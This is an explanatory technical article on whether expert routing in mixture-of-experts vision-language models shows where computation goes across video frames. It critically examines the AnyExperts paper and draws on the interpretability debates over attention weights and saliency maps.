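# Can expert routing in mixture-of-experts models be read as an allocation of computation across video frames?

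## How does a mixture-of-experts model process the frames of a video?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each piece of input. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) while the computation for each piece stays small. The review *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to early research on adaptive learning systems and dates its use at very large scale to 2020, when the translation model GShard reached 600 billion parameters.

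Several openly released models that answer questions about images and video are now mixture-of-experts models. In each of them, a small learned function called the router picks the experts for every piece of input, and software can log these choices as the model runs. Whether the log shows where in a video the model concentrates its computation depends first on how the video becomes input for the experts and on what the router computes from that input.

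### From video to tokens

*MoDES* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical model of this kind as having three parts. A vision encoder extracts features from an image or a video. A projector converts the features into the language model's input format. The language model then processes visual and text inputs together and generates the answer. This section follows Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4. In all three, only the language model contains experts.

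The language model processes tokens. Each token is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a small piece of the input, such as a word fragment or a patch of one video frame.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4, which has a mixture-of-experts version, gives a maximum video length of 60 seconds at one frame per second. The model therefore processes a one-minute clip as 60 still images. The user sets a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image, and the card recommends the lower budgets for video. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the rule for resizing each image to fit the budget. With a budget of 70, a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels shrinks to 528 by 288. The encoder cuts the smaller frame into 594 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, computes a vector for each patch and pools every block of three by three vectors into one. This produces 66 tokens per frame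 and 3,960 for the whole clip.

Other models differ in the details. Kimi-VL compresses each two-by-two block of features before a small two-layer network projects them, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that also merges two-by-two blocks, and that places a short text timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model, so visual information enters after the input stage too.

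The question becomes text tokens in the same sequence. Google DeepMind recommends placing images before the text, and its example code places the video before the question. The language model therefore receives the 60 frames in order, followed by the question, and generates the answer one token at a time.

### Attention and the causal mask

The language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two steps. Attention moves information between tokens. A feed-forward network then transforms each token on its own. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the standard layer as follows, where X holds the tokens that enter, Y the tokens that leave, and LN is a rescaling step:

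H = X + Attention(LN(X))

Y = H + FFN(LN(H))

Both lines add an update to a token's vector and leave the old content in place, so the token carries information forward even when a layer contributes little to it.

For each token, attention computes how relevant other tokens are to it and adds a mix of their contents, weighted by that relevance. Causal attention uses a mask to set the weight of every later token to zero, so a token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. This suits a model that generates text from left to right, since later tokens do not exist yet. In the clip above, a patch token in frame 10 can carry information from frames 1 to 9, but not from frame 11 or a question that comes after the video, so the router cannot use that later information when it chooses experts for the token.

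One exception to this rule is Gemma 4's vision encoder, where attention is not causal, so all patches of an image can exchange information before any of them reaches the language model. Some software can also relax the mask inside the language model. Docs.rs' *rlx-gemma 0.2.6*, third-party code for running Gemma models, has an option that lets tokens of the same image attend to each other in both directions.

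### The expert layer

In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token in a layer passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with N networks of equal or smaller size, called experts, and adds a router. It leaves attention unchanged.

The router is usually a single learned matrix. It multiplies the token's vector h and produces one score, or logit, for each expert. A softmax then turns the logits g into positive numbers that add up to one:

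pᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ)

Under top-k routing, the k experts with the highest scores run, and the others do nothing for this token. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts produce:

y = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(h), with the sum taken over the k selected experts

Suppose a layer with four experts and k = 2 receives one patch token. The router gives the experts the logits 1.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 0.5, which the softmax turns into 0.22, 0.03, 0.61 and 0.14. Experts 3 and 1 have the highest values, so only they run. If Expert 3 produces the vector (10, 0) and Expert 1 produces (0, 10), the layer's output is 0.61 × (10, 0) + 0.22 × (0, 10) = (6.1, 2.2). Experts 2 and 4 require no computation beyond the scoring.

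Models differ in how they set the weights. The two weights in the example add up to 0.83 because the softmax ran over all four experts, as in Huang and colleagues' formula. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the softmax runs only over the selected experts, so the weights add up to one for every token. In the example, they would be 0.73 and 0.27. Some models replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each expert separately.

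Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router computes. The remaining experts are then the "routed" ones. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, a study of how such models depend on their experts, list the configurations of three open models:

| Model | Layers with experts | Routed experts per layer | k | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
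| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 26 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | 1 |

The number after the "A" in these names is the count of active parameters, in rounded billions. Kimi-VL's language model, for example, has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion for each token. Gemma 4's shared expert is a dense feed-forward network that runs in parallel with the routed experts.

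### Load balancing

A router that only had to reduce the model's prediction errors could settle early on a few favourite experts. The rest would then receive little training and waste the capacity that the design is meant to provide. Load balancing counters this by spreading tokens more evenly over the experts. The basic method adds a penalty to the training objective, which *ST-MoE* (2022) writes as

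loss = α · N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a training batch whose top-scoring expert is expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives to expert i over the same batch, and α sets the strength of the penalty. *ST-MoE* uses α = 0.01, which is large enough to balance the load without overwhelming the main objective.

With four experts and even routing, every fᵢ and every Pᵢ equals 1/4, so the sum is 1/4 and the penalty is 0.01 × 4 × 1/4 = 0.01. If the router sends every token to one expert with full confidence, the sum is 1 and the penalty rises to 0.04. Multiplying by N keeps the penalty for even routing at α for any number of experts. *Switch Transformers* (2021) uses the same quantity, while the review by Zhang and colleagues leaves out N, which changes only the scale.

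The penalty applies to a whole batch of training tokens rather than to each frame or video, so a single frame can still load a few experts heavily. The penalty still makes a token's experts depend partly on load balancing, which is unrelated to the content of the video. Qwen3-VL's training used a penalty of this type, according to Ge and colleagues. Kimi-VL instead adds a learned correction for each expert to the routing scores, and this correction remains active after training.

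### What the routing record contains

A routing record logs which experts ran for each token at each layer, and with what weight. For the one-minute clip in Gemma 4, the visual tokens alone produce 3,960 × 30 × 8 = 950,400 entries. A plot with one value per frame has to compress these heavily, and it might show any of three quantities.

One is the identity of the experts. Two frames may use different sets of experts, and an analyst can count how often each expert runs on each frame. A small change in the router's scores can replace one expert with another. In the example above, if the logit of Expert 4 rose from 0.5 to 1.1, Expert 4 would replace Expert 1.

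The expert count, the number of experts that run for a token in a layer, is the quantity closest to computation. It is also the one that ordinary top-k routing holds fixed. Each token uses exactly k routed experts, so a frame with T tokens always uses

k × T expert selections per layer.

In Gemma 4, each frame of the clip uses 8 × 66 = 528 selections in every layer, and 15,840 over all 30 layers. A black frame uses as many as a frame that shows the event in question. Shared experts do not change this, since they add the same amount for every token. T can vary between images, but the resizing rule in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* sets it using only the image's height and width and the chosen budget. These are the same for every frame of a clip, so T is also the same.

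The third quantity is the weight, which scales an expert's output. An expert with a weight of 0.05 performs the same calculation as one with a weight of 0.6, so the weight does not measure computation. It does not fully measure influence either, because a heavily weighted expert may produce a small vector. If the softmax runs over all experts, the total weight of the selected ones differs from token to token, so a plot of total weight per frame would rise and fall while the amount of computation stayed constant.

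Because each token uses a fixed number of experts, a top-k model can use "more experts on this frame" only in the sense that the frame's tokens together use more distinct experts. In Gemma 4, the tokens of a 66-token frame can use as few as 8 distinct routed experts in a layer, if they all use the same ones, or as many as all 128. Either way, the layer performs 528 expert calculations for the frame.

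A model can spread its tokens over many more experts without running more experts per token. Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 each have 128 routed experts per layer and use eight per token. Ge and colleagues measured how widely each model spreads its image tokens, expressed as the number of equally used experts that would give the same spread. They found 96 for Qwen3-VL and 35 for Gemma 4.

In some top-k systems, a token can be processed by fewer than k experts. *Switch Transformers* limits how many tokens each expert can process, and a full expert does not process any more tokens sent to it. Those tokens receive less computation because the expert is full, not because the router assigned them less.

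A model can vary the number of experts with a frame's content only if its routing rule is adaptive, meaning that the number can differ from token to token. *AnyExperts* (2025) introduces such a rule, in which a small network gives each token an importance score that determines how many experts the token gets.

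## What has been reported about frames that matter to the question?

Researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics released *AnyExperts* in November 2025. It was a Findings poster at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. The researchers wanted to reduce the computation that top-k routing uses on redundant parts of images and video.

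Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Supplementary materials for AnyExperts* that frames highly relevant to the question receive higher importance scores and therefore activate "significantly more experts", while less informative frames activate fewer on average. The routing rule limits how large this difference can be.

### From importance score to expert count

The model uses the architecture of Ling-mini-2.0, a language model with 256 experts that normally runs eight of them for each token. The network that scores importance takes a token's normalised vector and produces a raw score s. A sigmoid function turns s into the importance score w, which lies between 0 and 1:

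w = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The network processes each token separately, so under causal attention the question can affect w only if it comes before the video.

The importance score sets the number of slots, K, that the token can fill with routing choices:

K = Kmin + (Kmax − Kmin) · w

With the published settings, Kmin = 8 and Kmax = 12, this becomes K = 8 + 4w. The router can fill some of the K slots with null experts, which the paper calls virtual experts. It chooses from 256 real experts and 64 null ones. A null expert returns the token's vector unchanged and requires almost no computation. The expert count is therefore K minus the number of null experts chosen for the token.

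| Importance score w | Slots K | Real experts if 20% of slots go to null experts | Real experts if none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 12.0 |

A token with w = 0.9 has nine times the importance score of a token with w = 0.1 but gets only 38% more slots. Even a token with w = 1 gets only 50% more than one with w = 0. The number of slots must also be whole, and *AnyExperts* gives no rounding rule. Rounding to the nearest whole number would give the tokens with w = 0.1 and w = 0.9 eight and twelve slots, while rounding down would give them eight and eleven. Under either rule, K can take only five values.

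The paper gives the "expected" number of real experts per token as between 6.4 and 9.6. These figures are 80% of 8 and 80% of 12, so they assume that null experts fill 20% of the slots, which the paper describes as their maximum share. A token can use more than 9.6 real experts, since one with 12 slots that chooses no null experts runs 12 real ones.

No published equation enforces the 20% maximum for individual tokens. The figure matches the share of null experts in the pool, which make up 64 of the 320 routing options and would receive 20% of the choices if the router used all options equally often. A load-balancing penalty pushes the router towards this average. It divides all choices of null experts in a training batch evenly among the 64 copies before comparing their load with that of the real experts. Like the penalties in ordinary top-k models, it applies to the batch, so the share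 can differ from token to token.

The importance score also changes which options win the slots. For each token, the model multiplies the router's logits r by a factor that depends on w:

r′ = r · (1 + αw) for real experts

r′ = r · (1 − αw) for null experts

The constant α is 0.01, so the factor changes a logit by at most 1%. Suppose a real expert and a null expert both have a logit of 2.0 for a token with importance score w = 0.9. Their new scores are 2.018 and 1.982, so the real expert ranks higher. The adjustment can change the ranking when the logits are this close, but rarely when they are further apart. It also has the intended effect only when the logits are positive. If both logits were −2.0, the new scores would be −2.018 for the real expert and −1.982 for the null expert, so a higher importance score would favour the null expert.

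The K options with the highest new scores then fill the slots. The model computes their weights by applying a sigmoid to each new score and dividing by the total, then multiplies all the weights by a constant.

### The evidence from video

The main evidence on video in *AnyExperts* is a figure with bar charts. Each bar stands for one frame, and its height is the total importance score of that frame's tokens. Yellow circles on the frames mark the objects needed to answer the question.

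In one example from the text, the prompt refers to a "painting". The bars are high in the first few frames, where the painting is visible, then stay low for several dozen frames in which it does not appear. They rise again around the 100th frame, when the painting comes back into view.

The supplement bases its general claim about question-relevant frames on two figures with further video examples. The text does not discuss any of these videos individually, so the published evidence consists of one example described in words and a small set of pictures. The text gives no correlation between importance scores and relevance, no count of the videos or frames that fit the pattern, and no rule for deciding which frames are relevant. It also does not explain how the researchers chose the examples.

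In the painting example, the importance score rises twice, far apart in the video, and the painting is in view both times, so something about those frames affects the score. The plot doesn't show whether the cause is the painting's relevance to the question, because a painting is a detailed object that might score high whatever the user asks. Checking this would require a control that is missing here, the same video with a different question.

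The still images in the two documents leave the same question open. In their heatmaps, regions with text score high and blank areas score low. In the prompts, names of key objects score high, while "the" and "a" generally score low. These differences could arise without any link between a particular question and a particular image. Other examples fit the idea of relevance more closely, such as a picture of a leaf in which, according to Gao and colleagues, the high scores concentrate on the target object.

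The bars also make the differences in computation look larger than they are, because they plot w and not the number of experts. For a frame with T tokens, the formula for K gives

total slots per layer = 8T + 4 · (sum of w)

The chart shows only the second part. Suppose that two frames have 100 tokens each, with average importance scores of 0.2 and 0.6. The second frame's bar is three times as tall as the first's (60 versus 20), but the frame receives 18% more slots (1,040 versus 880). The difference in real experts also depends on how often each frame's tokens choose null experts, which the bars do not show.

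### What trains the importance score

Nobody labels tokens as important or unimportant during training. The network that produces the score learns from the same objective as the rest of the model:

L = L_LM + 0.001 · L_TIR + 0.01 · L_Balance

The first term is the error in predicting the next token. The second, called token importance regularisation in the paper, is the average of w² over all tokens in the batch. The third is the load-balancing penalty.

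Training adjusts the score using gradients, which measure how a small change in w would change the objective L. Training can make the score track which tokens benefit from more experts only if some gradient reflects the effect of adding an expert. In the published equations, w affects L in three main ways, and none of them produces such a gradient.

One is a direct change to the token's vector h. The model makes the vector slightly longer in proportion to its importance score:

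h′ = h + αwh

The resulting gradient is

∂L/∂w = α · (h · ∂L/∂h′)

From this, the network learns whether a longer vector for this token would reduce the error. With α = 0.01, the vector can grow by at most 1%. According to the paper, this is the step that gives the importance network a distinct training signal.

The score also affects the weights of the experts that fill the slots. When a token's choices include both real and null experts with positive logits, a higher w shifts weight from the null experts to the real ones. The gradient measures whether that shift would help, but carries no information about experts the router didn't choose.

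The gradient of the regularisation term is proportional to w and lowers every score, which reduces the number of slots whatever the token contains. The paper lists limiting the number of activated experts as one of the term's purposes. The load-balancing penalty may also affect w if the model computes its routing probabilities from the adjusted logits, but that penalty rewards even use of the experts, not correct answers.

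The number of slots passes no gradient back to w. Increasing w from 0.10 to 0.11 raises K from 8.40 to 8.44, which rounds to the same whole number and leaves the choice of experts unchanged. When K reaches the next whole number, another option enters abruptly. In *SoftMoE*, Zasada, Struski and colleagues (2026) identify this as a general property of top-k routing, in which gradients cannot flow through the selection, so designers have to fix the number of experts in advance.

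*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to pass gradients to the router only through the selected experts during training. If a token is routed to eight experts, the model never computes what a ninth would have added, so the training objective doesn't compare using eight experts with using nine.

Some methods obtain a gradient for the number of experts, k. Zasada and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice of each expert with a selection weight between 0 and 1 and require the weights to add up to k. Because k no longer has to be a whole number, the model's output can change smoothly with it, and training can adjust it. They use this to learn the average number of experts for each layer within a fixed total. *AnyExperts* does not describe this relaxation or any other substitute for the missing gradient.

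The equations therefore train w to control how much to amplify a token's vector and how strongly to favour real experts over null ones. The rule then also uses w to set K. Tokens worth amplifying may also benefit from extra experts, since both could depend on how much a token contributes to the prediction. Testing this would require varying the number of experts given to the same tokens and measuring the change in the answers, which the paper does not report doing.

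### Ablations

An ablation removes or changes one part of a model to measure its contribution. The researchers ran their ablations on smaller versions of the training process, with about 1% of the data. For each version, they report a video score, the average of MVBench, VideoMME and OvOBench, which are three sets of questions about videos.

| Change to the model | Video score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.26 |
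| No scaling of token vectors | 44.63 |
| No adjustment of routing scores | 42.36 |
| α = 0.005 (default 0.01) | 40.99 |
| α = 0.05 | 46.11 |
| α = 0.1 | 45.24 |
| 10% null experts (default 20%) | 44.71 |
| 25% null experts | 45.39 |
| Wider importance network | 44.68 |
| Deeper importance network | 44.48 |

The paper calls the adjustment of routing scores "importance-aware routing", and removing it lowers the video score by 3.90 points. Scores fall on all three sets of questions, most of all on VideoMME, from 52.67 to 47.41. This ablation removes only the factors 1 + αw and 1 − αw. It leaves K = 8 + 4w in place, so both versions of the model vary the number of slots with importance. Despite the name, the ablation therefore does not test the value of giving important tokens more experts. None of the ablations fixes K while keeping the rest of the method, or gives the same range of slot numbers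 to randomly chosen tokens.

The results for α also raise doubts about how precisely these scores measure each part. The constant controls both the scaling of token vectors and the adjustment of routing scores. If the two effects were proportional to α and added up, halving it would lower the score by half of 1.63 points plus half of 3.90, to about 43.5. The reported score is 40.99, lower than the score after removing either part completely. A tenfold increase from the default, to 0.1, lowers the score by only about one point.

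*AnyExperts* attributes the drop at 0.005 to an importance signal that is too weak. Chance differences between training runs could also explain some of the drop. The paper reports only one score per setting, without repeated runs to show how large those differences are.

Outside video, Gao and colleagues report that the average score over three language tests falls from 70.88 to 57.21 with 25% null experts. They suggest that too many null experts weaken the model's grasp of complex language. However, almost the whole drop comes from one test, the science questions in ARC-C, where the score falls from 89.15 to 48.14. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, the same model improves from 81.58 to 83.09.

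Varying the number of experts may also improve a model for reasons unrelated to importance. In *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew the number at random from 6 to 10 for each token in each layer during training. Under their formula, about 29% of draws are 8, 23% each are 7 and 9, and 12% each are 6 and 10. The average is eight, so the expected computation matches that of ordinary top-8 training.

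Chai and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B in this way and raised its average over nine text tests from 56.42 to 58.44. In a smaller model trained from scratch, the average over eleven tests rose from 41.3 to 42.9. At test time, every token in these models used eight experts. A better allocation of experts to tokens cannot explain the gains, because the training allocation was random and the test allocation was equal. Chai and colleagues attribute the gains to experts ranked just below the usual cut-off also receiving some training.

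*AnyExperts* also varies the number of slots during training and could benefit from the same effect. The paper similarly attributes the model's good performance with fewer experts at test time to varied routing, which trains each expert thoroughly. A version of the model with random importance scores would show how much of the benefit depends on choosing the right tokens.

### Results with fewer experts

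For the model trained on the full data, using 10% fewer real experts per token makes no clear difference to video scores. Its average over the three video benchmarks is 57.27 with a reported average of 8.0 real experts per token and 57.51 with 7.2. The small rise comes from OvOBench, where the score goes from 44.83 to 46.22, while MVBench and VideoMME fall by 0.40 and 0.29 points.

*AnyExperts* also reports a much larger cut, from 8.0 to 4.8 experts (the headline 40% reduction in expert activations), with negligible loss on questions about general images and videos. Performance on language and text-heavy images dropped noticeably below about 7 experts. *AnyExperts* concludes that images and videos are highly redundant and that the model saves computation there without harming its answers.

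The published settings do not explain the average of 4.8. With at least eight slots per token and a fifth of them going to null experts, the average cannot fall below 6.4. The speech results in the supplement list seven budgets, from 4.8 to 9.6 in steps of 0.8, each 80% of a whole number from 6 to 12. This suggests that the researchers lowered the range of slots to reach 4.8, and that the averages are targets that assume a 20% share of null experts, not counts of the experts that ran.

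Judging whether the importance score makes this saving possible requires comparing the result with models that have no such score. The researchers trained separate top-k models without it, with k = 4, 6, 8 and 10. Reducing k from 10 to 4 lowered performance by 3.16 points on general image questions, 2.61 on text in images, and only 0.76 on video.

For video, these losses suggest that fixed routing holds up well when computation is scarce, although the paper presents them as evidence that it is brittle. The ordinary models kept almost all of their video performance with 60% fewer experts per token, and they had no mechanism for finding important frames. The fact that *AnyExperts* tolerates a 40% cut is therefore weak evidence that its importance score directs experts to the right frames. The speech results, for which the supplement gives figures for both methods, show a similar pattern. With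 eight experts, the error rate is 2.82% for *AnyExperts* and 2.84% for the ordinary model. *AnyExperts* has an error rate of 2.99% with 4.8 experts, compared with 2.98% for the ordinary model with four.

The comparison also suggests a limit on how much the expert count matters for video. In the frames that contain the answer, each token gets ten experts in the model with k = 10 and four in the model with k = 4. If this difference had a large effect on the answers, the two models should differ by much more than 0.76 points, unless the extra experts on the other frames did harm that cancelled the benefit. Under the rule in *AnyExperts*, two frames can differ by at most four slots per token, which is less than the six-expert difference between these models.

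This argument has limits. Each top-k model was trained with its own k and could adapt to it, so a model that loses experts only at test time may lose more points. The video score also averages over many kinds of questions, and a few that depend on small details could need more experts without changing the average much. But the 0.76 points are less than a fifth of the 3.90 points that the model lost without its routing-score adjustment, which changes each logit by at most 1% and doesn't change the number of slots. Taken at face value, these scores depend more on which options fill the slots, and with what weight, than on how many experts run.

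## What would make a per-frame routing plot an explanation?

In the painting example from *AnyExperts*, the bars are high while the painting is in view. A reader could take a plot like this to support any of four claims, each stronger than the one before it:

1. More computation ran on this frame.
2. The expert count tracks relevance to the question.
3. The count is high because the frame is relevant.
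4. The answer depends on the extra computation.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. The model may run more experts on the frames with the painting, but just as many on frames with a bookshelf or a crowd irrelevant to the question. The count may track relevance over many videos only because people film important objects from close up, and visible detail raises the count. And even if relevance itself raises the count, the model might give the same answer with the usual number of experts.

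| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| More computation ran on the frame | A record of the real experts that ran, and a stated way of counting them |
| The count tracks relevance | Independent labels of the relevant frames in many videos, and a comparison with chance |
| Relevance causes the high count | An experiment that changes which frames are relevant and keeps the images the same |
| The answer depends on the extra computation | An experiment that takes away the extra experts and changes nothing else |

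### Counting the computation

To support the claim about computation, an analyst needs only a routing record from a model that can vary how many experts it uses. The analyst still has to reduce that record to one number per frame, and the counting method can determine which of two frames gets the higher number.

A hypothetical model has two expert layers, in which real or null experts fill each token's slots. Frame A has 100 tokens and Frame B has 60. In layer 1, each token of Frame A uses seven real experts and one null expert, while each token of Frame B uses 12 real experts. In layer 2, each token of Frame A uses eight real experts, while each token of Frame B uses eight real experts and two null ones. The expert selections for Frame A's tokens mostly overlap and cover 40 distinct real experts per layer, while those for Frame B's tokens cover 70.

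| What the plot shows | Frame A | Frame B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selections of real experts, layer 1 | 700 | 720 | B |
| Selections of real experts, layer 2 | 800 | 480 | A |
| Selections of real experts, both layers | 1,500 | 1,200 | A |
| Average selections per token and layer | 7.5 | 10.0 | B |
| Distinct real experts, both layers | 80 | 140 | B |
| Average weight on real experts | 0.94 | 0.90 | A |

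The sum over both layers measures the expert computation used by the whole frame, and the average measures what a typical patch receives. Frame B therefore gets more computation per patch but not more in total. Frames within one clip normally have equal numbers of tokens, so the sum and the average rank them the same way. The rankings can differ when software drops redundant tokens or when an analyst compares clips of different shapes. They also differ for events of different lengths, since an event that lasts 40 frames gets about ten times as many selections as one that lasts four.

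Ge and colleagues met this problem when they compared image tokens with text tokens. In their test set, Qwen3-VL processed 18 image tokens for every text token, so an expert with no preference would get only 5.3% of its selections from text. In the raw counts, 60% of experts got less than 5% of their selections from text and could be mistaken for image specialists. When Ge and colleagues weighted the two kinds of token equally, the figure fell to 16%.

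As in top-k models, the number of distinct experts can rise without more computation. The weights in the last row assume that all the options a token chooses have equal scores. In *AnyExperts*, every token's weights have the same total, so the weight on real experts shows only their share of that total, not how many of them run. For example, a token with eight real experts and no null ones has more weight on real experts than a token with ten real and two null ones, although the second token runs two more real experts.

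Layers can differ as well. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that in models that answer questions about images, shallow layers attend mainly to text, while deeper layers attend to the image regions that contain the evidence. If routing varies similarly with depth, a plot of one layer could look quite different from a plot of all of them. An analyst who picks the layer after seeing the plots has many chances to find one that fits their explanation.

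### Faithfulness and plausibility

Even if a routing plot counts experts accurately, it may not explain the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

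Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgement or labels supplied by people. The yellow circles in *AnyExperts* can therefore help to test whether the count tracks relevance as people understand it, but not whether the model's answer depended on those frames. A mismatch between the count and the circles would not settle that either, because a model might identify the painting from a caption in another frame, and a faithful plot would then highlight the caption.

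A common test of faithfulness is erasure, in which the researcher removes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, such tests assume that each part contributes independently, though they do not necessarily endorse this assumption. It fits video poorly because neighbouring frames show nearly the same picture, so removing a single frame may barely change the output even if the model uses that frame.

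*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation more formally, with two conditions. The explanation must predict the effects of a given set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the states those interventions create. For *AnyExperts*, cutting a token from 12 slots to eight would stay within the range used in training. Removing all its experts would not, so a wrong answer might show only that the model was in an unfamiliar state.

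Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that strict faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs. They propose judging how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and inputs. A routing plot could be faithful enough to be useful for questions about small objects but not for questions about the order of events.

### The dispute over attention weights

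Attention weights raised the same problem years earlier. Researchers often highlighted the words with the highest weights and presented them as the reason for a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model used a recurrent network that read the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer combined these vectors, and the model made its prediction from the result.

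Their first experiment compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, attention's agreement was about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. For questions about CNN news articles, the values were 0.20 and 0.16. Agreement with gradients was much higher (about 0.65 for the reviews) in a simpler model that did not mix information between words before the attention layer.

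In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. This change was often tiny, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while the alternative highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. But in some cases, such as when a medical record indicated diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words carried most of the evidence.

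Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to how Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights. The component that computes these weights is trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an alternative explanation does not make the original false, since attention may provide "an explanation; not *the* explanation".

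They proposed four tests:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models whose attention weights were all equal. On two news tasks, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell by less than 0.01. They dropped these tasks, because a model that does not need attention cannot show whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random seeds.** They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For records without diabetes, the weights already varied widely between these models, so a large difference from an artificial set of weights meant little.
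- **A trained adversary.** They trained a model to copy the original predictions while moving its attention weights as far away as possible. It could do this on several tasks, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text.
- **Reuse in a simpler model.** They inserted fixed weights into a model that processes each word in isolation. For film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score of 0.905, equal weights 0.863 and the adversary's weights 0.700. On a task about anaemia, the adversary's weights did as well as the originals.

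The last test suggests that the original weights usually contain information about which words matter. The adversary shows that a model can still reach the same predictions with quite different weights. The two findings are compatible because they concern different claims.

Later work did not reach a general verdict. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) compared the effect of setting the largest weight to zero with that of removing a random weight. They described the result as tentatively positive, but in many cases neither removal changed the decision. *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, reports that the answer varies with the task and that attention does better on syntax. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) instead recommends methods designed to measure the importance of inputs. *Attention Meets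 Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still described the matter as unresolved. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) also points out that much of the evidence comes from older classifiers rather than models that generate text.

Recent experiments with images are mixed too. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, studied models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They hid each of 256 image patches in turn and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. In three versions of the medical model MedGemma, the correlation between a patch's attention and its effect ranged from −0.05 to −0.17. On a second dataset it was about +0.06. Attention is a poor guide to which patches the answer depended on, because the correlations are small and their sign changes between datasets.

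*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports the opposite for a model with a component that locates relevant image regions. Masking the regions that received the most attention lowered accuracy on questions about small details from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, found both patterns in the same models. The sharpness of attention's focus on one region had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct (0.001). But masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in one model and 11.3 in another. A component can be necessary for good answers even if the shape of its attention map doesn't help predict whether a particular answer is right.

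### Sanity checks for saliency maps

A saliency map is meant to mark the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examined whether popular methods of computing these maps depend on what the classifier has learned.

One check replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The other trained the classifier on images with randomly reassigned labels, which it could only memorise. A map that reflects learned knowledge should change in both cases. Maps from plain gradients and from a method called Grad-CAM did. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even when the whole network was random.

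Their maps nevertheless looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a simple filter with no training, produces very similar pictures. A match between the highlighted area and the object is therefore weak evidence that the map is related to the decision.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of these checks depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the check in which each image held several objects and only one determined the label. When an image contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because nothing else is there. Videos used to test routing should likewise contain several eventful stretches, with a question about only one of them.

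### Where the comparison with routing holds

A saliency map comes from a formula applied after the model has run, and that formula may have little connection to the decision. A router's choice is part of the run. If the record shows ten real experts for a token, those ten experts ran, so a routing plot can support the claim about computation without any of the checks a saliency map needs. But attention weights are also part of the run, and that did not settle whether they explain the output.

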